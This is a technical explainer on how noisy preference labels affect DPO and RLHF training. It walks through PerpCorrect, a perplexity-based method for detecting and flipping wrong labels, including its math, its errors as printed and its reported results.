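# Correcting noisy preference labels between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

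## How models learn from comparisons, and what a wrong label does

After a language model's initial training on bulk text, developers usually train it twice more. It first learns to reproduce example answers, then learns from comparisons in which a person or another model has labelled one of two answers as better. Some of these labels are the wrong way round. Preference label correction, done between the two rounds, looks for suspect labels and swaps them so that the second round starts from cleaner data. PerpCorrect, a method presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, set out this three-stage sequence. There are many alternatives, some of which leave the labels alone and change the training instead. Choosing between them requires knowing how a comparison changes a model and what happens when the comparison is wrong.

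### Example answers and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text before it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts, with answers from a team of about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

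The same probabilities yield perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model. For a response y of T tokens:

log PPL(y) = −(1/T) × [log π(token 1) + log π(token 2) + … + log π(token T)]

Here π(token t) is the probability the model gives that token after the prompt and all earlier tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A response has a perplexity of 4 if the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, and 1 if it gives every token a probability of 1. Dividing by T makes long and short responses comparable. Low perplexity means the response resembles what the model would write. After good SFT, this is some evidence of quality, but a fluent, false response can also have low perplexity.

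### Preference pairs and reward models

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so the second round of training uses preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses at a time and asked for a ranking, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. (One muddled ranking can therefore spoil several pairs at once.)

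To turn such labels into something a model can learn from, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. Each response has a hidden score r, and the probability that a labeller picks response a over response b is

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under this model, the probability that a response is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when the response leads by 1, and 0.95 when it leads by 3. The lower-scoring response is sometimes preferred, so a surprising label isn't necessarily a mistake.

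A reward model is a network that learns these scores from the pairs. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the labellers. The language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A penalty holds it near the SFT model, because the reward model's scores are trustworthy only for text of the kind it saw in training. A wrong label does its harm here through the reward model, since the PPO stage uses prompts and scores and never looks at the pairs again.

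### DPO and the margin

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that RLHF pursues, high reward with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. They used the fact that its ideal solution has a known form: the probability of a response is its probability under the reference model π₀, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty binds. Solving for the score gives

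r(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one subtracts their scores. What remains is the margin:

Δ = β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

The DPO loss is −log σ(Δ), the reward-model loss with Δ in place of the score difference. So the language model trains directly on the pairs, much as it did on the example answers.

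The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. Training normally starts from that same model, so every pair begins with Δ = 0. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, Δ is β log 4, or about 0.69 with β at 0.5. The margin Δ measures change relative to the reference, so it can be positive while the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference by training on the chosen responses, so wrong labels affect the reference model too.

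Each training step raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to 1 − σ(Δ). A pair that the model ranks against its label, with Δ = −3, gets a weight of 0.95, while a pair that it ranks in line with its label, with Δ = 3, gets 0.05. This is sensible on clean data because the largest updates come from pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

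### Random flips

Wrong labels are usually modelled as random flips. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that each pair has a true order and that the dataset shows it reversed with probability ε, the noise rate, where ε is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it swapping every label would make the dataset more accurate. The probability of a flip does not depend on the content of the prompt or the responses, which simplifies the mathematics but is also the least realistic assumption.

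What does a model learn from such labels? Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, work it out for reward models and for DPO alike. If labellers would truly pick response a with probability p, the flipped data show it winning with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and the best-fitting model reproduces that number. Take a pair whose true order is certain, so that p = 1. With ε = 0.2 the model fits a probability of 0.8, and its margin settles at log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, about 1.39. With clean labels the loss would go on rewarding a larger margin without limit. For a less clear pair with p = 0.7, the fitted probability is 0.62. Either way the distance from one half shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, but the better response stays ahead.

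With unlimited data, random flips only dilute the signal on average. But a real dataset mostly has one label per pair, and a large network can fit individual labels, including wrong ones. The DPO weights make this worse. At the start, every pair has weight 0.5, so the correct majority sets the direction of training. Suppose the model then learns the general pattern well enough that correctly labelled pairs sit at Δ = 3 and wrongly labelled ones at Δ = −3. With ε = 0.2, the wrong fifth of the data now supplies about 83% of the total weight (0.2 × 0.95 against 0.8 × 0.05). DPO gives the most weight to the labels that the model most confidently contradicts, and as Wang and colleagues point out, wrong labels are often among them.

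A pair with a large negative margin is often mislabelled, but it may instead be correct and difficult, the kind of pair from which the model has the most to learn. This ambiguity affects every method that uses the model's disagreement with a label to find wrong labels.

### How much alignment suffers

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage from wrong labels in a controlled experiment at Google Research. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering in helpful dialogue. To know which labels were correct, they treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on existing human comparisons, as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters went through SFT and then wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers paired at random. They trained it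 with DPO on the resulting pairs, then used the reward model to compare its responses with the SFT model's on held-out prompts. The win rate was the share of these comparisons that the DPO-trained model won.

They injected noise in three ways. The first was the coin described above. In the second, labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula with an adjustable temperature, so that close comparisons were mislabelled more often than lopsided ones, to imitate inconsistent human judgement. The third added random error to each response's score before comparing the scores, to imitate labels from an imperfect reward model.

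Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The paper's abstract mentions only the larger loss, and quoting it without the noise level makes ordinary datasets sound more fragile than they were in the experiment. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the SFT model more often than not, but at 50% it lost. At a given noise rate, the method of injecting noise made no significant difference.

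Theory gives a curve of the same general shape. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a noise-corrected form of DPO and a simplified class of models, that the bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Keeping the same bound as with clean labels would take about 2.8 times as many pairs at ε = 0.2 and about 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. In their experiments, plain DPO's performance also dropped sharply at high noise rates, though they acknowledge that it holds up in some settings.

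Gao and colleagues also tried some simple defences. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model did not help in general, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) did significant harm. Deleting low-confidence pairs helped against the two kinds of noise concentrated in closely scored pairs, even when it discarded more than half the data, but it did not help against random flips. The filter evidently sorted pairs by the gap between the judge's two scores, regardless of the label, so it could not single out random flips, which are equally common among close and distant pairs. The filter also used the judge's true scores, which nobody has in practice.

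These 2024 results come from a small model, and the same reward model both supplied the true labels and scored the results. The slopes may well differ for current systems. The three kinds of noise also don't include a consistent bias. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested one by flipping labels according to response length, so that they came to favour short responses. Once 20% of labels were flipped, Dr. DPO, a method designed to withstand noise, did worse than plain DPO.

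### Where "20 to 40%" comes from

Papers on this subject often open by stating that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. Wang and colleagues (2026), for example, cite Gao and colleagues, who took the range from a table of earlier results. The table's only entry for human labels is 19 to 37%, which Gao and colleagues describe as the share of noisy preferences from crowd workers and credit to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

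Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students, to compare chatbot answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and measured how often two of them agreed. On the first turn, they agreed 81% of the time with ties left out and 63% with ties included. The 19% and 37% are therefore rates of disagreement, not error rates, since there was no correct answer to check the votes against. The 37% also includes cases where one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner, which is not really a flipped label. The table's other rows concern AI labellers and reward models, and don't directly measure human mistakes.

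Even if every disagreement between annotators were due to error, the noise rate would be lower than the disagreement rate. Two annotators who each err independently with probability ε disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 19% then corresponds to an ε of about 11%.

The same conversion works for other agreement figures. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced their training data and 77.3% in a separate group. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreement was 70% on which response is more helpful and 86% on which is more harmless, so agreement depends on the question as well as the annotator. The last column below is calculated by treating each figure as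 the chance that two annotators agree.

| Annotators | Agreement | Noise rate if every disagreement were an independent error |
|---|---|---|
| RMB, helpfulness | 70% | 18% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training labellers | 72.6% | 16% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, separate group | 77.3% | 13% |
| TaP | nearly 80% | about 11% |
| Zheng and colleagues, without ties | 81% | 11% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 86% | 8% |

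All of these fall within the 5 to 20% range that the handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as a rule of thumb for real annotation noise. That range is a better starting guess than 20 to 40%, but it is still a guess. Agreement figures can't reveal errors that come from a bias annotators share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Error and honest disagreement

The conversion also assumes that every disagreement involves a mistake, but the best evidence is against this. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two human-labelled datasets. Preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. These counts exclude pairs on which every annotator's preference was slight or tied. Annotators strongly favoured opposite responses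 on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs on which annotators diverged and classified the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53, and which response is better depends on the reader. Underspecified prompts were a cause in about a fifth of the pairs. The "errors" class, at 14% and 24%, covers faults in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, so these percentages don't measure how many labels were wrong.

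Such pairs have no true label to restore, and a "correction" would replace one person's taste with another's. In the Bradley-Terry model, their p is near one half, which is different from having a high ε. The data cannot always distinguish the two. If 62% of labels favour one response, the true preference may be 70% with a fifth of the labels flipped, or 62% with no errors.

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of data-cleaning methods, notes that no ground truth exists for the correctness of preference data, and grades the methods by the quality of the models trained on the cleaned data. Most tests of methods for finding wrong labels instead flip some labels deliberately. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps the preferred and rejected responses in each pair of a public dataset independently, at rates from 5 to 30%. The experimenters know which labels they flipped, but not which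 were wrong to begin with. If a tenth of the original labels were already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels gives a true error rate of 26% rather than 30%, because some of the flips correct existing mistakes.

### Where one can intervene

Methods for limiting the harm from wrong labels act at different points. PerpCorrect and the methods in *Clean First, Align Later* repair or delete suspect pairs before training. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues leave the data unchanged and rewrite the loss so that the effect of flipped labels cancels on average. *Learning Where It Matters* gives less weight to pairs with brittle margins, which a small change to the model would upset. *PLC-DPO* corrects labels during training. Before training, suspect labels have to be identified using another model. During training, the margin can be used instead, but by then the wrong labels have already helped to shape it.

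## The three-stage pipeline step by step: correction by perplexity

PerpCorrect finds wrong labels with a surrogate model, an auxiliary language model used only for this purpose. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts this search in Stage II of a three-stage pipeline, and almost everything new is in that stage. Stage I is SFT, and Stage III aligns the model on the corrected pairs with DPO or any other method that learns from preferences.

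### Stage I: supervised fine-tuning

Kong and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers that Stanford researchers released in 2023. They then use three copies of the resulting SFT model. One becomes the surrogate, another is the frozen reference model for the final alignment, and the third is the model that this alignment trains.

Alpaca is separate from the preference data, so the wrong labels cannot influence any of these copies. Some pipelines lack this protection. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that some developers run SFT on the chosen responses from the same dataset they later use for preference training.

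### The PPLDiff score

Stage II gives each pair a score, PPLDiff, the difference between two log perplexities:

PPLDiff = log PPL(prompt + chosen) − log PPL(prompt + rejected)

If the chosen response has a perplexity of 4 and the rejected one a perplexity of 8, PPLDiff is log(4/8), or about −0.69. Swapping the labels changes only the sign, giving +0.69. A model that has learned the right preferences should assign higher probability to good responses than to bad ones, so correctly labelled pairs should mostly have negative scores and wrongly labelled pairs positive ones.

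The formula computes perplexity over the prompt and response together, whereas perplexity is often calculated on the response alone. If the two responses are equally long, the prompt's log probabilities cancel in the subtraction, but its tokens still count in the average, so a long prompt pulls PPLDiff towards zero. If the lengths differ, the prompt can create a difference by itself. Suppose a 50-token prompt has an average negative log probability of 3 per token, and both responses average 1. With a chosen response of 50 tokens and a rejected one of 200, the log perplexities are 2.0 and 1.4. PPLDiff is then +0.6, which looks like evidence of a wrong label even though both responses have the same average log probability per token.

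### Why an ordinary model cannot find the errors

Calculating PPLDiff with the SFT model and skipping the rest of Stage II doesn't work. When Kong and colleagues plotted the scores from a model that had not yet learned from preferences, they found a single bell-shaped curve centred near zero, with right and wrong labels mixed together.

They also measured the average PPLDiff of 14 publicly available models on four preference datasets, taking 10,000 pairs from each. Averaged over the datasets, the models' scores ranged from −0.019 to −0.058. On SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, the average was positive for all 14 models, meaning that they assigned slightly lower probability to the preferred responses than to the others. The half of the models that were chat or instruction-tuned did no better as a group. Llama 2 7B, for example, averaged −0.040 before chat training and −0.037 after it.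 Training a model on one set of preferences is evidently not enough for it to detect labelling mistakes in another dataset.

An average could hide good separation of individual pairs if separate groups cancelled out, but Chen and colleagues checked more directly by measuring how often a model gives the preferred response the higher probability per token. Apart from the treatment of the prompt, this ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a negative PPLDiff. On one validation set, it was 53% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 54% for Zephyr 7B DPO, a model trained with DPO, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also found that SFT on preferred responses did not raise ranking accuracy significantly. They note that this is unsurprising because such training contains no information about the relative quality of the two responses in a pair.

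### Teaching the surrogate what counts as better

Kong and colleagues supply that information by training the surrogate with DPO on a small set of clean pairs, whose labels they know to be correct. About 50 are enough in their experiments. (Their printed objective maximises the DPO loss, but the loss has to be minimised, because maximising it would train the surrogate to favour the rejected responses.) After this training, the scores of correctly labelled pairs in the noisy dataset fall and those of wrongly labelled pairs rise, even though the surrogate has not yet trained on any of them.

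The formulas for PPLDiff and the DPO margin Δ show how far a score can move. For two responses of equal length,

PPLDiff after training = PPLDiff before training − Δ / (βT)

where β is the DPO constant, T is the number of tokens in the prompt plus one response, and Δ measures the change since SFT. Kong and colleagues set β to 0.1. For a text of 100 tokens, a comfortable margin of 3 therefore lowers PPLDiff by only 0.3.

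Suppose a correctly labelled pair of this length starts with a PPLDiff of +1, perhaps because its better response contains rare words. The surrogate would need a margin of 10 to bring the score down to zero. If the surrogate were trained on this pair, DPO's weight on it would already have fallen to 0.05 at a margin of 3, so the remaining updates would be tiny. This is why DPO rarely reverses a ranking that the reference model has wrong, a result that Chen and colleagues both prove and observe. It also helps explain why the scores of correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs still overlap heavily after the first round of surrogate training.

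Kong and colleagues train the surrogate with a higher learning rate than they use in the final alignment (0.001 against 0.0003) and with smaller batches. They don't explain the choice, but it makes sense because the surrogate has to separate pairs and never writes answers for users, so it can drift far from the SFT model without harming the final model.

Pairs could instead be scored by Δ, which leaves out the SFT model's starting inclination. Kong and colleagues do not test this, but Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) report a related comparison in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself*, where they used several signals to decide how much weight each pair should get during training. On a dataset with 30% injected noise, reward accuracy was 95.8% with PPLDiff alone and 88.4% with the DPO loss alone. Since the DPO loss depends only on Δ, this favours PPLDiff, at least within their weighting method. A third signal,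 the model's uncertainty about individual tokens, gave 84.7%, and all three together gave 97.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the gain from combining them to blind spots in each signal, which for PPLDiff include fluent falsehoods.

### Fitting two mirrored curves

The surrogate now gives every pair in the noisy dataset a score, but nobody knows which scores belong to wrong labels. PerpCorrect infers this from the overall distribution. Kong and colleagues assume that the scores of correctly labelled pairs follow a normal curve with its centre at −m, and those of wrongly labelled pairs a normal curve of the same width with its centre at +m. With s for the standard deviation and N for the normal density, the height of the combined curve at a score z is

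(1 − ε) × N(z; −m, s) + ε × N(z; +m, s)

The mirror image arises because a wrong label reverses the sign of a pair's PPLDiff score. If the errors are random flips, the scores of the wrong pairs therefore mirror those of the correctly labelled pairs. If annotators make most of their mistakes on pairs whose responses are close in quality, the wrong pairs cluster near zero and the second curve no longer reflects the first. The fit still produces estimates, but they describe the data less well.

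The only remaining unknowns are ε, m and s. Kong and colleagues estimate them with the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, which dates from the early 1960s. Gavin (2026) explains in *The Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm for nonlinear least squares curve-fitting problems* that the method fits a formula to data by minimising the sum of squared errors. Starting from a guess, it calculates how small changes in the unknowns would alter the curve, adjusts them in a way that should reduce the error, and repeats. In PerpCorrect, the data are the observed density of PPLDiff scores, and the fit needs no individual labels.

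Fitting the curve presents two practical difficulties. First, the formula gives exactly the same curve for ε = 0.2 with the correct pairs centred at −1 as for ε = 0.8 with the correct pairs centred at +1, so an implementer has to impose the assumption that most labels are right. The standard algorithm can't do this by itself because it handles only unconstrained problems, according to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. Choosing sensible starting values or reformulating the unknowns can keep ε between zero and one half. Second, when m is close to zero, the two curves nearly coincide and almost any ε fits equally well, which is another reason to train the surrogate first.

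### Where to draw the line

The threshold is the score at which the two weighted curves cross. To its right, a pair is more likely to be wrongly labelled than correctly labelled, and PerpCorrect flips it. For the two mirrored curves, the crossing is at

τ = (s² / 2m) × log[(1 − ε) / ε]

With ε = 0.2, a clean mean of −1, a noisy mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the threshold τ is 0.32 × log 4, or about 0.44. It is above zero because most labels are right before correction. A PPLDiff of zero provides no evidence either way, so the label still has a 20% chance of being wrong. That chance reaches 50% at a PPLDiff of 0.44 and about 85% at 1.

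Flipping every label above the 0.44 threshold corrects 15.1% of the dataset's labels, but it also makes 2.8% wrong that were correct and misses 4.9% that were already wrong. The noise rate falls from 20% to about 7.7%, compared with 10.6% for a threshold of zero.

The gain depends strongly on how far the surrogate has separated the curves. The table below repeats the calculation for two other distances, with the same noise rate and standard deviation.

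| Means of the two curves | Threshold | Correct labels spoiled | Wrong labels missed | Noise after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.89 | 3.3% | 13.7% | 17.0% |
| −1 and +1 | 0.44 | 2.8% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| −2 and +2 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The method recovers nearly all the original labels when the curves are well separated, but when they are poorly separated, it flips few labels and about a third of those flips are mistakes.

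Kong and colleagues print PerpCorrect's threshold rule the wrong way round. In both the main text and Algorithm 2, they treat pairs above the threshold as clean and flip those below it. This contradicts their definition of PPLDiff, their figures, and the slides for their conference talk, where they state that clean pairs have the lower values. In the example above, following the printed rule would flip most of the correct labels and keep most of the wrong ones, raising the noise rate from 20% to about 92%.

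### Further rounds

After training on 50 pairs, the surrogate still leaves a large overlap between the curves. PerpCorrect therefore repeats the process, using the pairs about which the surrogate is most certain as additional training data. Each round has five steps:

1. Train the surrogate further with DPO on the clean pairs, plus any pairs selected in an earlier round.
2. Calculate PPLDiff for every pair in the noisy dataset.
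3. Fit the two curves.
4. Estimate how much noise correction would leave. If this is the lowest estimate so far, find the threshold and save a corrected copy of the dataset.
5. Select the pairs with the most extreme scores for the next round of surrogate training.

The algorithm trains the surrogate on pairs from both ends of the PPLDiff ranking. It keeps the labels of the pairs with the lowest PPLDiff, which are almost certainly correct, and before training swaps the labels of those with the highest, which are almost certainly wrong. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the surrogate as a proxy model trained on both clean and noisy samples, which is accurate if "noisy" refers to the labels before the swap.

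According to the main text, the number of pairs selected for round t is (t − 1) × α × the size of the dataset, with α = 0.02. For Golden HH, a test dataset with 12,066 training pairs, the first round uses only the clean pairs, the second adds about 241 others, and the fifth adds about 965. The fitted noise rate, ε, determines the split between low-scoring and high-scoring pairs. With ε at 0.2, the 965 would consist of the 772 pairs with the lowest scores and the 193 with the highest.

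In the worked example, about one in six pairs above the threshold has a correct label. Among the 1.6% of pairs with the highest scores, the share selected in the fifth round, only about one in 400 does. The surrogate can therefore learn from pairs that are much more reliable than the threshold decisions.

This is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has helped to assign. The usual danger is that if the surrogate has picked up a false pattern, its most confident mistakes become training data and strengthen the pattern. PerpCorrect partly guards against this by selecting the pairs afresh each round, so a mistaken choice can drop out, and by always making its flips in the original dataset, so wrong flips don't accumulate across rounds. It also keeps the clean pairs in the training set throughout. By the fifth round, though, 50 clean pairs are only about 5% of what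 the surrogate trains on, and the surrogate keeps whatever it learned from earlier selections.

The paper is inconsistent about the schedule. Its Algorithm 2 introduces the extra pairs one round later than the main text does, and an appendix on running time uses t × α instead of (t − 1) × α. The same appendix gives α as 2, which would select more pairs than the dataset contains. The plausible value is 0.02, given in the list of experimental settings.

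### Estimating the noise that remains

More training doesn't always separate the curves better, so PerpCorrect keeps the corrected dataset from the round with the smallest estimated remaining noise. The estimate is the area under the lower of the two weighted curves:

ε′ = ∫ min{(1 − ε) × N(z; −m, s), ε × N(z; +m, s)} dz

At every score, the threshold rule classifies labels according to the higher curve, so the lower curve shows the mistakes. To the right of the threshold, these are correct labels that the algorithm flips, and to the left, they are wrong labels that it keeps. In the worked example, ε′ is again 7.7%. Calculating it requires no additional labels and very little computing time.

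The estimate is only as accurate as the fit, and it measures how well the surrogate separates the pairs, which can differ from how often the surrogate is right. Suppose the surrogate learns from the 50 clean pairs that longer responses are better, which is true of 70% of the pairs in the dataset. With 20% of labels flipped at random, 62% of labels would favour the longer response. The surrogate could separate these pairs cleanly from the other 38%, and the fit would then put ε at 38% and the remaining noise close to zero. After correction, every label would favour the longer response and 30% would be wrong, up from 20% at the start.

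ε′ would not reveal the problem, because by construction it can never exceed the fitted noise rate, ε. Correction therefore always appears to have helped or, at worst, done nothing. The fitted ε is more informative, because 38% is suspiciously high for most human-labelled data. Checking a random sample of the flipped pairs by hand would be an even better safeguard.

### Stage III: alignment on the corrected data

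The final stage returns to the SFT model and trains it on the corrected pairs. Besides DPO, Kong and colleagues try SLiC, which stops increasing a pair's margin Δ once it reaches 1, and IPO, which penalises margins above or below one half. They also try PPO, with a reward model trained on the corrected pairs. None of these methods needs modification, because the correction changes only the data.

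Developers can also use Stage II's estimate of the remaining noise, ε′, in cDPO and rDPO, two variants of DPO with robust losses that require the share of wrong labels as an input. They usually choose this value by cross-validation, training repeatedly with different guesses and comparing the results on held-out data. PerpCorrect's estimate makes those runs unnecessary. In the worked example, the right setting after correction would be 7.7% rather than 20%.

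However, a single error rate only roughly describes the remaining noise. The robust losses assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which is no longer true after correction. In the example, about 6% of the labels that PerpCorrect kept are wrong, compared with 16% of those it flipped. The remaining errors are also concentrated among pairs that were ambiguous to the surrogate or that it confidently misclassified. The fitted curves could give each pair its own probability of error, but Kong and colleagues use the threshold and a common ε′.

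### What it costs

Most of the additional computing time goes into calculating PPLDiff for the whole dataset in every round. This needs only a forward pass, in which the model calculates the probability of each token in a text. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to change the model, which takes about twice as long as the forward pass. Kong and colleagues therefore count each round of scoring as one third of an alignment run, so T rounds take as long as T/3 runs. With T = 5, as in their experiments, Stage II should take about 1.7 times as long as the alignment itself.

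In practice it took about as long, roughly 12 hours for each, so the pipeline needed 24 hours where ordinary alignment needed 12. Kong and colleagues explain the difference by the 32-bit arithmetic of their optimiser, which slowed down the alignment run and made scoring look cheap by comparison. Their theoretical count ignores the surrogate's own training as negligible. On the schedule in the main text, the pairs selected over five rounds add up to about a fifth of the dataset, so this is a small cost but not nothing. (Algorithm 2 numbers its rounds from 0 to T, which would make six rounds of scoring rather than five.)

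Kong and colleagues used QLoRA, which stores the original model in compressed form and trains only a small set of added weights. Each experiment needed only one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Training finished within 24 hours on Golden HH and within 72 hours on OASST1, a set of 17,939 training pairs from volunteer-written conversations.

The surrogate was the same size as the final model in all of these experiments. Kong and colleagues list the repeated training and scoring among the method's main limitations, and they acknowledge that much of the scoring is redundant because many pairs are clearly on one side of the threshold after an early round. The other limitation they name is the human effort of preparing the clean pairs, which the running times don't include.

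## What perplexity correction achieved and where it fails

Kong and colleagues tested PerpCorrect in 2024 on two public datasets, flipping 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the training labels at random. Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, has 654 test pairs, and OASST1, which covers 35 languages, has 951. They trained Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's smaller phi-2, and compared PerpCorrect with plain DPO and the robust losses cDPO and rDPO.

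Their measure was reward accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the response labelled chosen. (They describe it as a winning rate of "policy generations", which sounds like a comparison of written answers, but they name no judge who could have compared them.)

### Results with DPO

The table gives the average reward accuracy at each noise rate.

| Dataset and model | Noise rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PerpCorrect, then DPO |
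|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden HH, Llama 2 7B | 10% | 92.53% | 96.04% | 96.65% | 97.51% |
| | 20% | 82.62% | 90.85% | 95.22% | 96.24% |
| | 30% | 68.50% | 83.23% | 93.90% | 95.53% |
| | 40% | 53.15% | 65.60% | 90.45% | 94.92% |
| OASST1, phi-2 | 10% | 66.94% | 67.30% | 63.95% | 71.34% |
| | 20% | 62.61% | 61.44% | 59.47% | 69.04% |
| | 30% | 58.44% | 54.87% | 56.45% | 68.27% |
| | 40% | 52.42% | 49.21% | 45.20% | 68.49% |

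On Golden HH, PerpCorrect's lead over plain DPO grows from 5 points at 10% noise to almost 42 at 40%, where DPO does little better than chance. But rDPO recovers 37 of those 42 points without changing any labels. At 10 and 20% noise, which is closer to the estimates for human-labelled data, PerpCorrect is only about one point ahead of rDPO. One point is six or seven test pairs, and repeated runs of the same method varied by roughly that much. With phi-2 on the same dataset, PerpCorrect leads rDPO by more at 40% noise (96.39% against 84.55%), although rDPO's results there had a standard deviation of almost 8 points.

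The evidence for correction is stronger on OASST1. There, rDPO does worse than plain DPO at every noise rate, and cDPO beats plain DPO only at 10% noise. At 40% noise, models trained with either robust loss rank fewer than half of the pairs correctly, while PerpCorrect stays above 68%.

Plain DPO's collapse is surprising because at 40% noise most labels are still right, so a model that learned only the general pattern would rank most pairs correctly. The models probably memorised individual labels, which a lower learning rate or fewer passes through the data might have reduced. Kong and colleagues used the same learning rate and β for all the alignment methods and don't report tuning each one separately. They also report no run on the unflipped labels, so their results don't show how much of the lost accuracy PerpCorrect restores.

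### Reward models and other losses

In the PPO experiments, reward accuracy instead refers to the reward model, which is trained before reinforcement learning. The figures therefore don't cover the language model that reinforcement learning produces.

A reward model trained with 40% of the labels flipped still reached 86.29%, compared with 53.15% for DPO on the same labels. Training a separate reward model therefore avoided most of the damage, at least for ranking test pairs. Correcting the labels first raised the reward model's result to 93.17%. At 10% noise, correction lowered it slightly, from 96.64% to 96.38%.

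Kong and colleagues also combined PerpCorrect with four other losses. The next table shows how many points PerpCorrect added to each method's reward accuracy with Llama 2 7B on Golden HH.

| Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +4.98 | +13.62 | +27.03 | +41.77 |
| SLiC | +0.25 | +7.27 | +19.21 | +36.02 |
| IPO | +0.66 | +4.93 | +18.65 | +35.92 |
| cDPO | +2.08 | +6.46 | +11.74 | +22.76 |
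| rDPO | −0.66 | −0.20 | +0.87 | +5.28 |
| PPO (reward model) | −0.26 | +1.33 | +3.78 | +6.88 |

At 10% noise, the choice of loss mattered at least as much as the correction. IPO on the uncorrected labels reached 98.07%, higher than DPO reached on the corrected labels. IPO on the corrected labels gave the best results in the paper, from 98.73% at 10% noise to 97.56% at 40%.

Adding a robust loss after correction does not always help. At 40% noise, corrected labels gave 94.92% with plain DPO, 95.73% with rDPO and only 88.36% with cDPO. The paper doesn't explain the drop with cDPO. The noise estimate ε′, which cDPO takes from PerpCorrect, may have been too high, although rDPO uses the same estimate and its result did not drop.

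### How many labels came out right

Kong and colleagues flipped the labels themselves, so they could have counted how many of the flips PerpCorrect found. They don't report this count or compare ε′ with the true share of remaining errors. To explain IPO's good results, they conjecture that little noise remained.

The conjecture is plausible for Golden HH. After PerpCorrect corrected labels with 40% noise, DPO trained on them scored 94.92%, compared with 92.53% for DPO trained on uncorrected labels with 10% noise. This suggests that fewer than 10% of the corrected labels were still wrong, assuming the remaining errors were about as harmful as random flips.

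The same argument is much weaker for OASST1. The final models agree with only about 70% of the held-out labels there, and the surrogate probably doesn't do much better, since it has the same size and starting point. At 40% noise the recorded labels carry little information, so the correction must rely heavily on the surrogate. A large share of the labels in the corrected dataset may therefore still differ from the originals.

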